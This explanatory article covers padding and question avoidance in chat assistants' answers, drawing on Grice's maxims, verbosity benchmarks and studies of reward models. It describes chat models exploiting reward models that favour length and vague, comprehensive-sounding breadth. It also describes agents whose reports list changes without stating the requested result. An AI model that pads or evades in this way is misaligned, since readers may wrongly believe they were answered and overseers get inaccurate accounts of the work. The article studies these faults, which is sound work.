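# Padding and question avoidance in AI-generated answers

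## Padding, tangents and unanswered questions

Chat assistants based on large language models often write more than a question calls for. Some of the excess is padding, which is text that a reader could delete without losing the answer, its support or a caveat the reader needs. Question avoidance is a different fault, in which a reply never gives the information the user asked for. The term describes only the text and does not imply that the model meant to evade the question. A reply can have either fault or both, as in the following invented example.

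A user asks whether a country's central bank, if it could not borrow abroad, could pay for six months of imports. The bank holds $60 billion in reserves: $24 billion in gold, $30 billion in foreign securities and $6 billion in claims on the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Imports cost $8 billion a month. The assistant replies:

> The country's reserves have three main components. Gold accounts for $24 billion, or 40 percent. Central banks have held gold since the days of the gold standard, and many still value it in uncertain times. Foreign securities account for another $30 billion. These are mostly government bonds, which earn interest and trade in large markets. The remaining $6 billion consists of claims on the IMF, including special drawing rights, an asset the Fund created in 1969. Together these holdings form an important buffer against external shocks, and how long the buffer lasts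 depends on several factors, including the cost of imports.

This answer omits the one calculation needed to settle the user's yes-or-no question, 60 divided by 8. Everything in it is true, and it might help someone who wanted an introduction to central bank reserves. A direct answer would be "Yes, the reserves would pay for 7.5 months of imports, but only 4.5 months if the bank could not sell its gold." That is roughly the minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for the person asking.

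### Why the gold belongs in the answer

Six months of imports cost $48 billion. The bank has enough to pay for them only if its gold is counted, since it has $60 billion with the gold and $36 billion without it. How that $36 billion divides between securities and IMF claims doesn't change the answer. Even without the IMF claims, the bank would have $54 billion in gold and securities, enough for 6.75 months.

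The official definition of reserves supports this. The IMF's *Functional Categories in External Accounts*, a chapter of its balance of payments manual, defines reserve assets as external assets "readily available to and controlled by monetary authorities" for purposes such as paying for imports when other finance fails. Gold, securities and claims on the IMF qualify, but undrawn credit lines do not, so the user's condition that the bank cannot borrow does not reduce the $60 billion. An asset also does not count if something blocks its use. If the bank had pledged the gold as collateral, for example, a statistician applying the definition would count only $36 billion in reserves. The caveat about gold is therefore a doubt about whether $60 billion is the right figure to divide.

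A caveat belongs in the answer only if it could change the verdict and has some real chance of applying. A caveat about the securities meets the first condition, because without the $30 billion of bonds the rest pays for 3.75 months. It would also meet the second if the user had mentioned that a foreign government had frozen the bonds. But the example assumes ordinary traded government bonds, and selling $24 billion of gold in a hurry is arguably more doubtful than selling those.

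The IMF's *Guidance Note on the Assessment of Reserve Adequacy and Related Considerations* (2016) warns that the composition of reserves can have a substantial impact in periods of stress, mainly through how easily the bank can sell the assets and through changes in exchange rates. This is a reason to mention composition where it affects what the bank can spend, but the padded reply gives the composition without explaining that effect.

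The same note contains a tangent, which is padding that stays on the general topic but does not help answer the question. The note describes import cover, the number of months of imports that reserves would pay for, as a traditional yardstick with a usual benchmark of three months. It adds that the yardstick has become less useful for countries that have opened up to foreign finance. Both facts are accurate and authoritative, but neither helps this user, who has already chosen six months as the test and wants to know whether the bank passes it. If the user had asked whether the reserves were adequate, the benchmark would be an important part of the answer, and its weakness for financially open countries would be a useful caveat. A reader therefore has to know the question to tell whether a sentence is padding.

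### Saying too much and not answering

Whether a reply answers the question is separate from whether it contains padding, so there are four combinations. The examples below use one line to represent each kind of reply to the reserve question.

| | Brief | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes, for 7.5 months, or 4.5 if the gold cannot be sold. | Yes, for 7.5 months, or 4.5 if the gold cannot be sold; the reserves also include special drawing rights, which date from 1969. |
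| Avoiding | That depends on how strong the reserves are. | The reserves consist of gold, securities and IMF claims, each of which has its own history and plays its own part. |

Directness here means only that the reply states an answer to the question as asked. "No, only five months" would be direct and wrong.

The distinction matters mostly because the two faults need different repairs. An editor can fix the padded direct reply by deleting everything after the semicolon. Cutting the padded avoiding reply doesn't help, because it contains no answer. It leaves something like the brief avoiding reply, which is quicker to read but no more useful. An instruction to keep answers short therefore addresses padding but may leave avoidance untouched. It can even do harm if the model drops the caveat about the gold to save words.

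Length is also a poor guide to whether a reply is any good. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a cooperative task in which one model sends messages and another, the builder, acts on them. Message length correlated only weakly with the correctness of the resulting move for every pairing, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones. The stronger of two builder models depended less on how much the message contained and more on its content. The result applies only loosely to people reading answers, but it does show that a longer message isn't necessarily more useful, even when the reader has to act on every word.

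### What a reader assumes

The philosophy of language gives a reason to think padding does more than waste a few seconds of the reader's time. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people treat conversation as a cooperative activity and expect each contribution to be what the shared purpose requires at that point. He sorted the more specific expectations into four groups, covering how much information a speaker gives (quantity), whether it is true and well founded (quality), whether it is relevant (relation) and how clearly the speaker puts it (manner).

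The maxims of quantity and relation matter most here. Quantity requires a speaker to be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. These two halves correspond fairly well to question avoidance and padding. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), which tests small language models on such rules, includes a simple violation of each half. Asked what he ate for supper, Thomas breaks the first by replying "A dish" instead of "Tomato soup". Asked who his neighbor is, he breaks the second by naming Mr. Tom and adding that Mr. Tom lives in a house. These faults are easier to spot than the one in the reserve reply. Almost anyone can see that living in a house is not news about a neighbor. The origin of special drawing rights may well be news to the user, who has to think for a moment about the question to see that this information doesn't help.

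Grice's category of Relation consists of a single maxim, "Be relevant". He admitted that the phrase conceals hard problems, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. A baking example partly makes up for the lack of a definition. Someone mixing the ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. The book is off topic, while the oven cloth is a tangent because it relates to baking but is of no use at this stage.

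Grice was not sure that the maxim of quantity needed its second half, the rule against giving too much information. Excess information might merely waste time, though Grice thought it could also confuse hearers by raising side issues, or mislead them into supposing that the speaker had a particular point in providing it. Grice also suggested that a demand for relevance might make the separate rule unnecessary. For judging AI answers, this suggestion seems right in method as well as theory. The history of gold in the reserve reply is a fault because it does not bear on the question, and there would be nothing wrong with a reply of the same length that worked through three real doubts about the $60 billion.

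The misleading effect depends on readers' usual assumption that a reply is relevant. In Grice's example, a driver standing by a stopped car says that the petrol has run out, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by hasn't said so, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. The reserve reply can work the same way. When an assistant answers a question about paying for imports with a breakdown of assets, a reader who assumes the assistant is being cooperative will infer that the breakdown bears on the question. The reader then supplies the connection, and may wrongly believe that the reply contained an answer.

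Only some departures from the maxims have this effect. A speaker can break a maxim so blatantly that the hearer looks for a hidden message. In Grice's example, a letter of reference for a philosophy post praises only the candidate's English and attendance, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Two maxims can also clash, as when someone asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France" because they know nothing more exact. That reply gives less information than was needed, but it is honest. A quiet violation, however, is liable to mislead, according to Grice. The padded reserve reply is a quiet violation, since it looks like an answer and nothing signals that the answer is missing. Rogers and Norton's *The Artful Dodger* links listeners' failure to notice such dodges by human speakers to the same assumption of relevance.

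Grice offers two explanations for why people assume that speakers follow the maxims. The first is that people do talk this way, having learned to in childhood, and would find the habit hard to drop. The second, which Grice preferred but did not claim to have established, is that anyone who wants to give or receive information has reason to take part in conversations that follow the maxims, since other conversations would not be worth having. Both explanations concern people with purposes of their own. A chat model's writing habits come from its training, so whether readers should trust its replies in the same way depends on what that training rewards.

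### Preference training, reward models and automated judges

Training begins with a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model can therefore go off on tangents before anyone has rewarded it for doing so.

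Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. In Lambert's outline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train it to follow users' questions. Then they collect human preferences. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an annotator sees two candidate answers to the same query and chooses one. Finally, developers adjust the model to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

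People cannot read every answer the model produces during the final stage, so a reward model stands in for them. This is a second model, which developers train on the annotators' choices to give any reply a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula. For a query x and two replies y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

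P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, and the training data contain only the choice, with no record of the reason for it. An annotator who picks the long reserve reply because it looks well informed leaves the same kind of mark as one who picks the short reply because it answers.

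An automated judge does a similar job at a different point, when researchers want to evaluate finished replies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes it as a language model that receives criteria or a rubric and applies them to another model's output. The judge may score a reply, choose between two, rank several or write a critique, which are the main forms listed in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time on general chat tasks. They also have known biases, such as favoring their own output and being swayed by the order in which two replies appear. Getting the same verdict twice is little reassurance, because *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias toward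 one position.

Relevance appears to be especially hard for such judges. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label replies to Reddit questions as following or breaking each of Grice's maxims. Two people checked 150 of the labels for each maxim. They accepted 94 and 92 percent of them for quality, 71 and 82 percent for quantity, and only 51 and 73 percent for relation. A larger judge might well do better, but the definitions would make it hard for any judge to separate padding from avoidance. The quantity label covers both unnecessary detail and omissions, so a failing mark does not show which fault the reply has. The relation label depends on whether the reply addresses the post without changing topic, and the padded reserve reply could easily pass because it stays on reserves throughout.

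## What fills long answers, and how much of it there is

### Six kinds of text

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) examines how much energy chat models spend on unneeded text. It gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five collections, mostly factual or procedural, and compared their replies with the answers supplied in the collections, most of them written by people. For questions about tweets, the human answers averaged 4 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while GPT-4o-mini averaged 23 and Gemma-2-9B averaged 45. The gap was proportionally smaller for questions that needed longer answers. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, people averaged 68 tokens and GPT-4o-mini averaged 123.

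To find out what the extra text was, the researchers read 300 replies and drew up six categories. Two of the researchers then labeled passages in another 500 replies by category. The last column below shows which categories count as padding.

| Category | Example from the paper | Share of text | Padding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when the user asks for the capital of France | 42% | No |
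| Additional information | A remark that Paris is a center of art and culture | 21% | Usually |
| Reasoning or explanation | Working through 2 + 2 before giving 4 | 11.5% | Sometimes |
| Conversational | "I hope that helps!" | 5% | Yes |
| Redundant | Explaining how Holland relates to the Netherlands, then explaining it again | about 2% | Yes |
| Irrelevant | A remark about American recipes after naming Columbus as the discoverer of America | 18% | Yes |

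The paper's text gives no figure for redundant passages, so the 2 percent is simply what the other five categories leave over.

The core answer made up about 42 percent of the text. Some of the other 58 percent may not be padding, because readers sometimes need an explanation. The three categories that are padding by any definition make up about a quarter of the text, or nearly half if all the additional information is counted too. For questions this simple, the true figure is probably closer to half, since few people who ask for the capital of France need information about its art.

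These shares also depend on which models the researchers picked, because some of them kept writing for far too long. Phi-3-mini averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every collection, with a hard limit of 2,000. One annotated reply about time zones goes on to discuss Halloween and the recent cold weather. This looks more like the base model that ran on about the governor of Florida than like an assistant giving too much detail. Gemma-2 and the two OpenAI models mostly produced minimal answers with a moderate amount of additional information. All 12 models are now old, and the share of irrelevant text has probably fallen below the 18 percent found here. Additional information may have increased, since GPT-4o-mini and the Llama 3 models already wrote more of it, and more explanation, than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did.

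The labels are fairly rough. Only 50 replies had labels from both annotators. Their agreement on those was 0.764 out of 1, and they disagreed most about redundancy. GPT-4o did much worse at applying the categories, scoring 0.391 against the human labels. The annotators did not check correctness, so a "minimal answer" could be wrong.

Models seem to pad their answers to harder questions differently. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 363 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. Nineteen engineers compared a reply from GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5 with the human answer the asker had accepted. They found unnecessary background, summaries or digressions in 69.1 percent of the model replies and 5.8 percent of the human ones. They also judged 65.7 percent of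 the model replies redundant, against 4.4 percent of the human ones. Redundancy here often meant several alternative solutions to one problem. The model replies contained an average of four separate solutions, as counted by a language model.

A list of alternative fixes isn't always padding. If a post doesn't make the cause of a bug clear, the second suggestion may be the one that works, though an expert who can see the cause doesn't need it. The engineers also knew from the questionnaire which answer came from a model, and most questions had only one judge. The engineers' expectations may have widened the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 69 to 6.

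### Excess length when a few words would do

Padding is easiest to measure when everyone agrees on what a sufficient answer would be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test called YapBench from 304 prompts of this kind. Sixty are nearly empty messages, such as "42" or a row of smileys, where the best reply is a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, cutting it down until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. The score for a reply is

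excess = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the reply in characters and B is the length of the minimal sufficient answer.

One prompt asks for the largest planet in the solar system. The minimal sufficient answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. GPT-3.5-turbo replied with that one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 all added facts about the planet, roughly in the manner of this invented reply:

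> Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system. It is a gas giant about 143,000 kilometers across, roughly 11 times as wide as Earth, and more than twice as massive as all the other planets combined.

The paragraph has 204 characters, so its excess is 204 − 7 = 197. Its first sentence alone has 50 characters and an excess of 43, though few readers would call an ordinary complete sentence padding.

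Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's overall index by averaging the median excess from each of the three groups. Using medians limits the influence of a few very long replies, and averaging them gives each group equal weight regardless of its size. For gpt-5.2, the index is (190 + 49.5 + 21) / 3 = 86.8. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Nearly empty messages | Single facts | One line of code | Index |
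|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| gpt-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| gpt-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| glm-4.5 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 | 1427.0 |

The full ranking has 76 entries for 62 models, because the researchers tested some models both with and without a reasoning mode. The shortest replies came from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The last-place entry, glm-4.5, had an index 63 times as high.

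Nearly nine tenths of the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2 comes from the nearly empty messages, so the gap does not show that assistants have generally become wordier as they have become more capable. On single facts their medians differ by only 13.5 characters, and both are about the number of characters needed to put a fact into a sentence. The shortest factual answers came from gpt-5, with a median excess of 8.5 characters.

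The minimal answer is also most debatable for nearly empty messages. When the prompt was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote a long reply covering Douglas Adams, molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. GPT-5.2 mentioned the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and asked what the user wanted to do with the number. GPT-5.2's reply would also get a fairly high excess score, but it's hard to see much wrong with it.

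Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for 57 models and found a weak upward trend (r = 0.21), with release date accounting for roughly 4 percent of the variation. If there were no trend, 57 unrelated models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in nine. Models from the same company are related, which weakens the evidence further. The published results stop with models from late 2025, but the researchers maintain an online leaderboard for newer ones.

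There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers sent the prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company usually adds in its own chat product, so the same model may write more or less in an app. They also did not check whether the replies were correct, because they reasoned that almost any model can answer these questions. A wrong answer, such as "Saturn" for the planet question, would therefore still have an excess of zero.

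The extra text can contain errors. When asked for the smallest planet, grok-4.1-fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. A one-word answer would have been right. The excess score measures the length of the added text, not whether it is correct.

### Extra claims about government services

Counting characters works less well when a proper answer takes a paragraph. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) counts factual claims instead. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions about British government services, with reference answers. A language model generated both from 2,781 gov.uk pages. The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four of OpenAI's closed models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply and each reference answer into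 single claims. Verbosity is the number of claims in the reply minus the number in the reference answer.

On average, every model's replies contained more claims than the reference answers, from 5.4 extra for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku also had the highest average score for agreement with the reference answers, 0.87 out of 1. This score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reply's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1.

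The two results for Claude 4.5 Haiku are a little odd together. If most of its extra claims had been tangents, the reference answers would not have supported them and precision would have dropped. Even with perfect recall, an average score of 0.87 requires the references to support at least 77 percent of the claims in an average reply. Either much of the excess repeated or subdivided facts already in the reference, or the small model that checked the claims was lenient. Majithia and colleagues describe the longest replies as containing tables and "repeated or loosely related information", which at least partly fits the first explanation. The scores give little support to a stronger claim by the Open Data Institute, the London organization where several of the researchers work, which warned in a public statement that very verbose models swamp people with unrelated information.

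The reference answers aren't minimal either. One question asks how to book a driving theory test and what information the booking requires. The reference answer covers this, but it also recommends studying the official manual and describes the parts of the test. A reply that included the same extra material would still have a verbosity of zero. The published figures may therefore understate how much longer replies are than they need to be.

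### What changed when models wrote less

If the excess were all padding, a model could drop it without making the answer worse. Poddar and colleagues tried several ways of getting shorter replies. Adding "Only provide the minimal answer" to the question cut the length by about 60 percent on average, and "Answer briefly" cut it by about 38 percent. Showing the model ten similar questions with answers of a suitable length made little difference. Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on human-written answers didn't help either, as its replies came out about 25 percent longer relative to the reference answers.

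The researchers checked whether the shorter replies were still good by measuring how much their wording overlapped with the reference answers, again as precision and recall. They call the loss of recall marginal, which seems too generous for the strictest instruction. The averages below come from the paper's figures for ten open models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
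|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 52.1 |
| "Answer briefly" | 19.8 | 49.0 |
| "Only provide the minimal answer" | 30.0 | 42.6 |

For Gemma-2-9B, the strictest instruction lowered recall from 57 to 37. Some of this loss is harmless. When asked how many meters are in 29 centimeters, the model cut a worked conversion down to "0.29", which is enough for a reader who wanted the number. This reply has low recall against a full-sentence reference answer because recall measures shared wording. The score therefore can't distinguish this case from one where the model left out a fact the reader needed.

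An instruction to be brief can also change the substance of a reply, because the model writes a new reply instead of trimming the one it would otherwise have written. One user wanted to play music from an iPhone on an LG television. Gemma-2-9B recommended AirPlay, Apple's wireless system, when it was told to give only the minimal answer. When it was told to answer briefly, it first said to switch on Miracast, a rival system that iPhones do not support.

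In the CitizenQuery-UK experiment, Majithia and colleagues put three sample questions and answers before the real question to show models the expected style. According to the Open Data Institute's statement, factual accuracy dropped. The statement describes the experiment as "forcing models to be more concise and direct", which overstates what the researchers did. The prompt they print with the examples also asks for a "concise, factual response", but they did not test the effect of that instruction by itself.

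With the examples, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower for agreement with gov.uk. The change was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 8.4 extra claims to 5.0 while its score fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 16.6 extra claims to 15.9, and its score fell by 0.01. The sixth model, ChatGPT 5.2, scored 0.01 higher, but with only 500 questions a change that small could easily be chance. The other five models made more claims with the examples, so this was a weak test of brevity.

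A model's score can fall without the model making more false statements. A reply loses recall if it omits a fact in the reference answer, and it loses precision if it includes a true claim that the reference lacks. The paper reports only the combined score, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from errors and how much from omissions. The Open Data Institute is more careful on its page introducing the report than in its statement, and says there that a model made to say less "sometimes" gets more things wrong.

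### Replies that never answer

YapBench measures padding but provides almost no evidence about avoidance, because its factual questions are so easy that nearly every model answers them. Poddar and colleagues do not report how many replies lacked a minimal answer, though they could in principle have counted them. In about 19 percent of the annotated replies, the minimal answer was not at the beginning, but most of these replies gave it later, usually after some pleasantries.

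Majithia and colleagues used a classifier, a small model that sorts replies into categories, to find replies that abstained from answering. They counted four of its six categories as abstention. One of these is close to question avoidance: it covers replies that give general information when the user asked for specifics, even if they express no uncertainty. Without the sample answers, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0 to 1.4 percent. A human check found that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of valid answers, so only the highest rate, Kimi-K2's 1.4 percent, can be distinguished from classifier error.

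Avoidance may be more common than the abstention count. The researchers counted an abstention only when the classifier was at least 92.5 percent confident, and they do not report how many it missed. Fluent replies made of generalities are probably among the easiest to miss.

Refusal counts also miss replies that avoid the question. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer and gave no substantive information. A reply that discussed the disease at length without answering the patient's question would not count. Over 3,600 replies per model, GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent and Gemini-3-Flash never refused.

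The hardware questions come a little closer to a direct count of avoidance. The engineers judged that 28 of the 363 model replies (7.7 percent) completely missed the core of the accepted answer. Some may have avoided the question, but others may have proposed a wrong solution, or a different one that also works, since, as Hu and colleagues point out, an accepted answer is not necessarily the only good one. A reply that offers the wrong fix for a bug is still direct in the sense used here, so 7.7 percent is not a rate of avoidance.

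*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) directly counted missing answers in replies from agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps and then report back. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each worked through four scripted projects, two in research and two in business. Together they wrote 480 replies. Another model took the role of the person who had asked for the work and looked in each reply for a sentence that answered that person's latest message. It found none in 73 replies, or 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest unusable replies overall, but 7 of its 60 replies still did not answer the request.

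The researchers describe this kind of reply as listing the changes the agent made without ever stating the result the person wanted. The reply about central bank reserves has the same fault.

The 15 percent figure is uncertain, partly because the paper gives no separate accuracy for the verdict that an answer is missing. Five people checked 300 replies, and the reading model agreed with their majority 82 percent of the time, but they judged whether each reply was usable, and a reply could also fail because it contained unexplained names or was in the wrong language. The 480 replies also come from only 32 conversations on four projects, so other projects could easily give a different rate. Many of the replies followed long stretches of work that the user never saw, unlike replies to ordinary questions in a chat assistant. There appears to be no comparable count for hard questions in ordinary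 chat.

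## How training on preferences rewards length and breadth

Much of this extra text probably comes from the way developers train chat models. If annotators slightly prefer longer replies, the reward model can learn to give those replies higher scores. A chat model trained to raise its scores can then develop a strong tendency to write long replies.

The Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r_A − r_B), converts the reward scores of two replies into the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one is 200 words longer and the extra words add 0.6 to its score. People should then prefer the longer reply about 65 percent of the time, since σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. Training runs this calculation in reverse. If annotators picked the longer reply in 65 out of 100 such pairs, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring it about 0.6 higher.

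A 65 percent preference sounds mild, since the shorter reply still wins a third of the time. The final stage of training does not preserve that third. There the developers adjust the chat model to raise

r − λD

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the chat model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the price of moving. An extra 0.6 is available on every question. As long as the added words cost less than that in λD, training pushes the model to write them every time, even for people who would have picked the shorter reply.

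### The experiments of 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much preference training rewards length in practice. They trained small Llama models on three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD is synthetic, with both replies written by a language model, one of them under instructions that made it worse.

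"A Long Way to Go" measured how preference training changed replies on three datasets. The average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and reward scores rose too. To see how much of the rise came from length, the paper grouped replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2 percent of the gain on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, and the rest came from replies getting longer.

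They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The table shows how often a panel of OpenAI models preferred the resulting replies over those the same model wrote before preference training. For the last column, the researchers took eight replies from the original model and kept the longest.

| Collection | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
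|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues warn that the OpenAI judges may be biased toward long replies, but the last column suggests that such a bias isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight replies were longer than those from length-only training, yet they scored barely above chance or slightly below it.

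Singhal and colleagues suggest that rewarding length alone worked because the model was also penalized for moving away from the original model. Repetitive filler would have incurred a large penalty, so the model had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively. Consistent with this, the length-only win rates fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD when they removed the penalty. The added text may therefore have been useful, but the experiment still shows that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons worked little better than a word count.

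The comparisons favored longer replies only slightly. Always guessing that the longer reply had won would have been right 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 60 percent on Stack and 63 percent on RLCD. Yet among eight replies to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The researchers traced this to what the models learned. On most training pairs the two scores were close, meaning the model had low confidence in which reply was better. When the gap was wide, the longer reply usually scored higher, including in some pairs where the shorter one had won. Length is easier to learn from the data than most of what makes one answer better than another.

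Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in reward models trained on Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They call the link between score and length strong, but the rank correlations they report for three models are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18. A reward model's correlation with length is also a poor predictor of how much longer the chat model's replies will become. Replies became about a third longer during training with the reward model that had the weakest correlation, but only 2 percent longer with the one that had the strongest.

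### What later work changed

Both 2023 papers mostly treat the effect of length as linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve instead, using newer models. Scores rose steeply with length among short replies, flattened among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly among the longest. If so, the invented gain of 0.6 for 200 words would not repeat indefinitely, and a model would gain little by writing ten pages. The pressure to add length is greatest on short replies, and the minimal sufficient answer to a simple question is usually short.

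Recent reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47, including in some models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias. Training chat models against a reward model can also still make their output longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training of this kind doubled Qwen3-8B's average output on a set of hard chat questions, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. (These counts may include reasoning that a user would not see.) With a reward rescaled to take length into account, the same model's score on those questions rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and its average output grew by 7 tokens. Preference training can evidently improve a model a great deal with almost no increase in length, which was not clear in 2023.

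### Breadth that sounds comprehensive

A correlation between length and score can't establish whether length itself raises the score or something that accompanies it does. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by constructing pairs of replies that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about the one the user asked about).

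To make a pair, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to weaken the feature again. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original answer. Rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother phrasing, so comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those traces with the feature.

Each feature had 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were research questions about language technology. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

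The paper uses two measures. For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the version with less. Then

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[people prefer the version with more] |

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the version with more of the feature a higher score. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

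Suppose a reward model scores the vague version higher in six pairs out of ten and people prefer it in two. Skew is 60 percent for the model and 20 percent for people. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and people differ, could be anywhere from 40 percent, if people's two pairs are among the model's six, to 80 percent, if neither is. Similar skews do not guarantee agreement. For sycophancy, the reward models scored the agreeable version higher about as often as people preferred it, but their choices differed from people's on about 41 percent of pairs.

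Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with people, averaged 39.4 percent over the five features. The models did best on structure, where both they and people strongly favored lists. On the length pairs, the models favored the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people on more than half the pairs.

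Vagueness is the feature closest to the faults in the reply about central bank reserves. The instruction for making an answer vaguer is to give "an overview that sounds comprehensive by briefly touching upon a wider range" of aspects, without enough detail about any of them. The opposite instruction is to cover the aspect most relevant to the question in more depth, while keeping the length roughly the same. Because the two versions differ in breadth and depth but little in length, a bias toward long replies can't be the main reason when a reward model scores the vague version higher.

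One of the questions asks how language technology researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses training neural networks on ambiguous dialogues and teaching them to recognize what kind of clarification a user needs. The vague answer has headings such as data, evaluation, applications and challenges, and says under each that the field has many approaches. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

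This question calls for an overview, so breadth alone is not a fault. But a reader of the vague version learns only that evaluation methods exist, not what any of them are. That version might pass a lenient test of directness, but it comes close to question avoidance.

The paper also correlates the amount of each feature with the verdicts on the constructed pairs. On average, people weakly disfavored these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model moderately favored them (+0.36).

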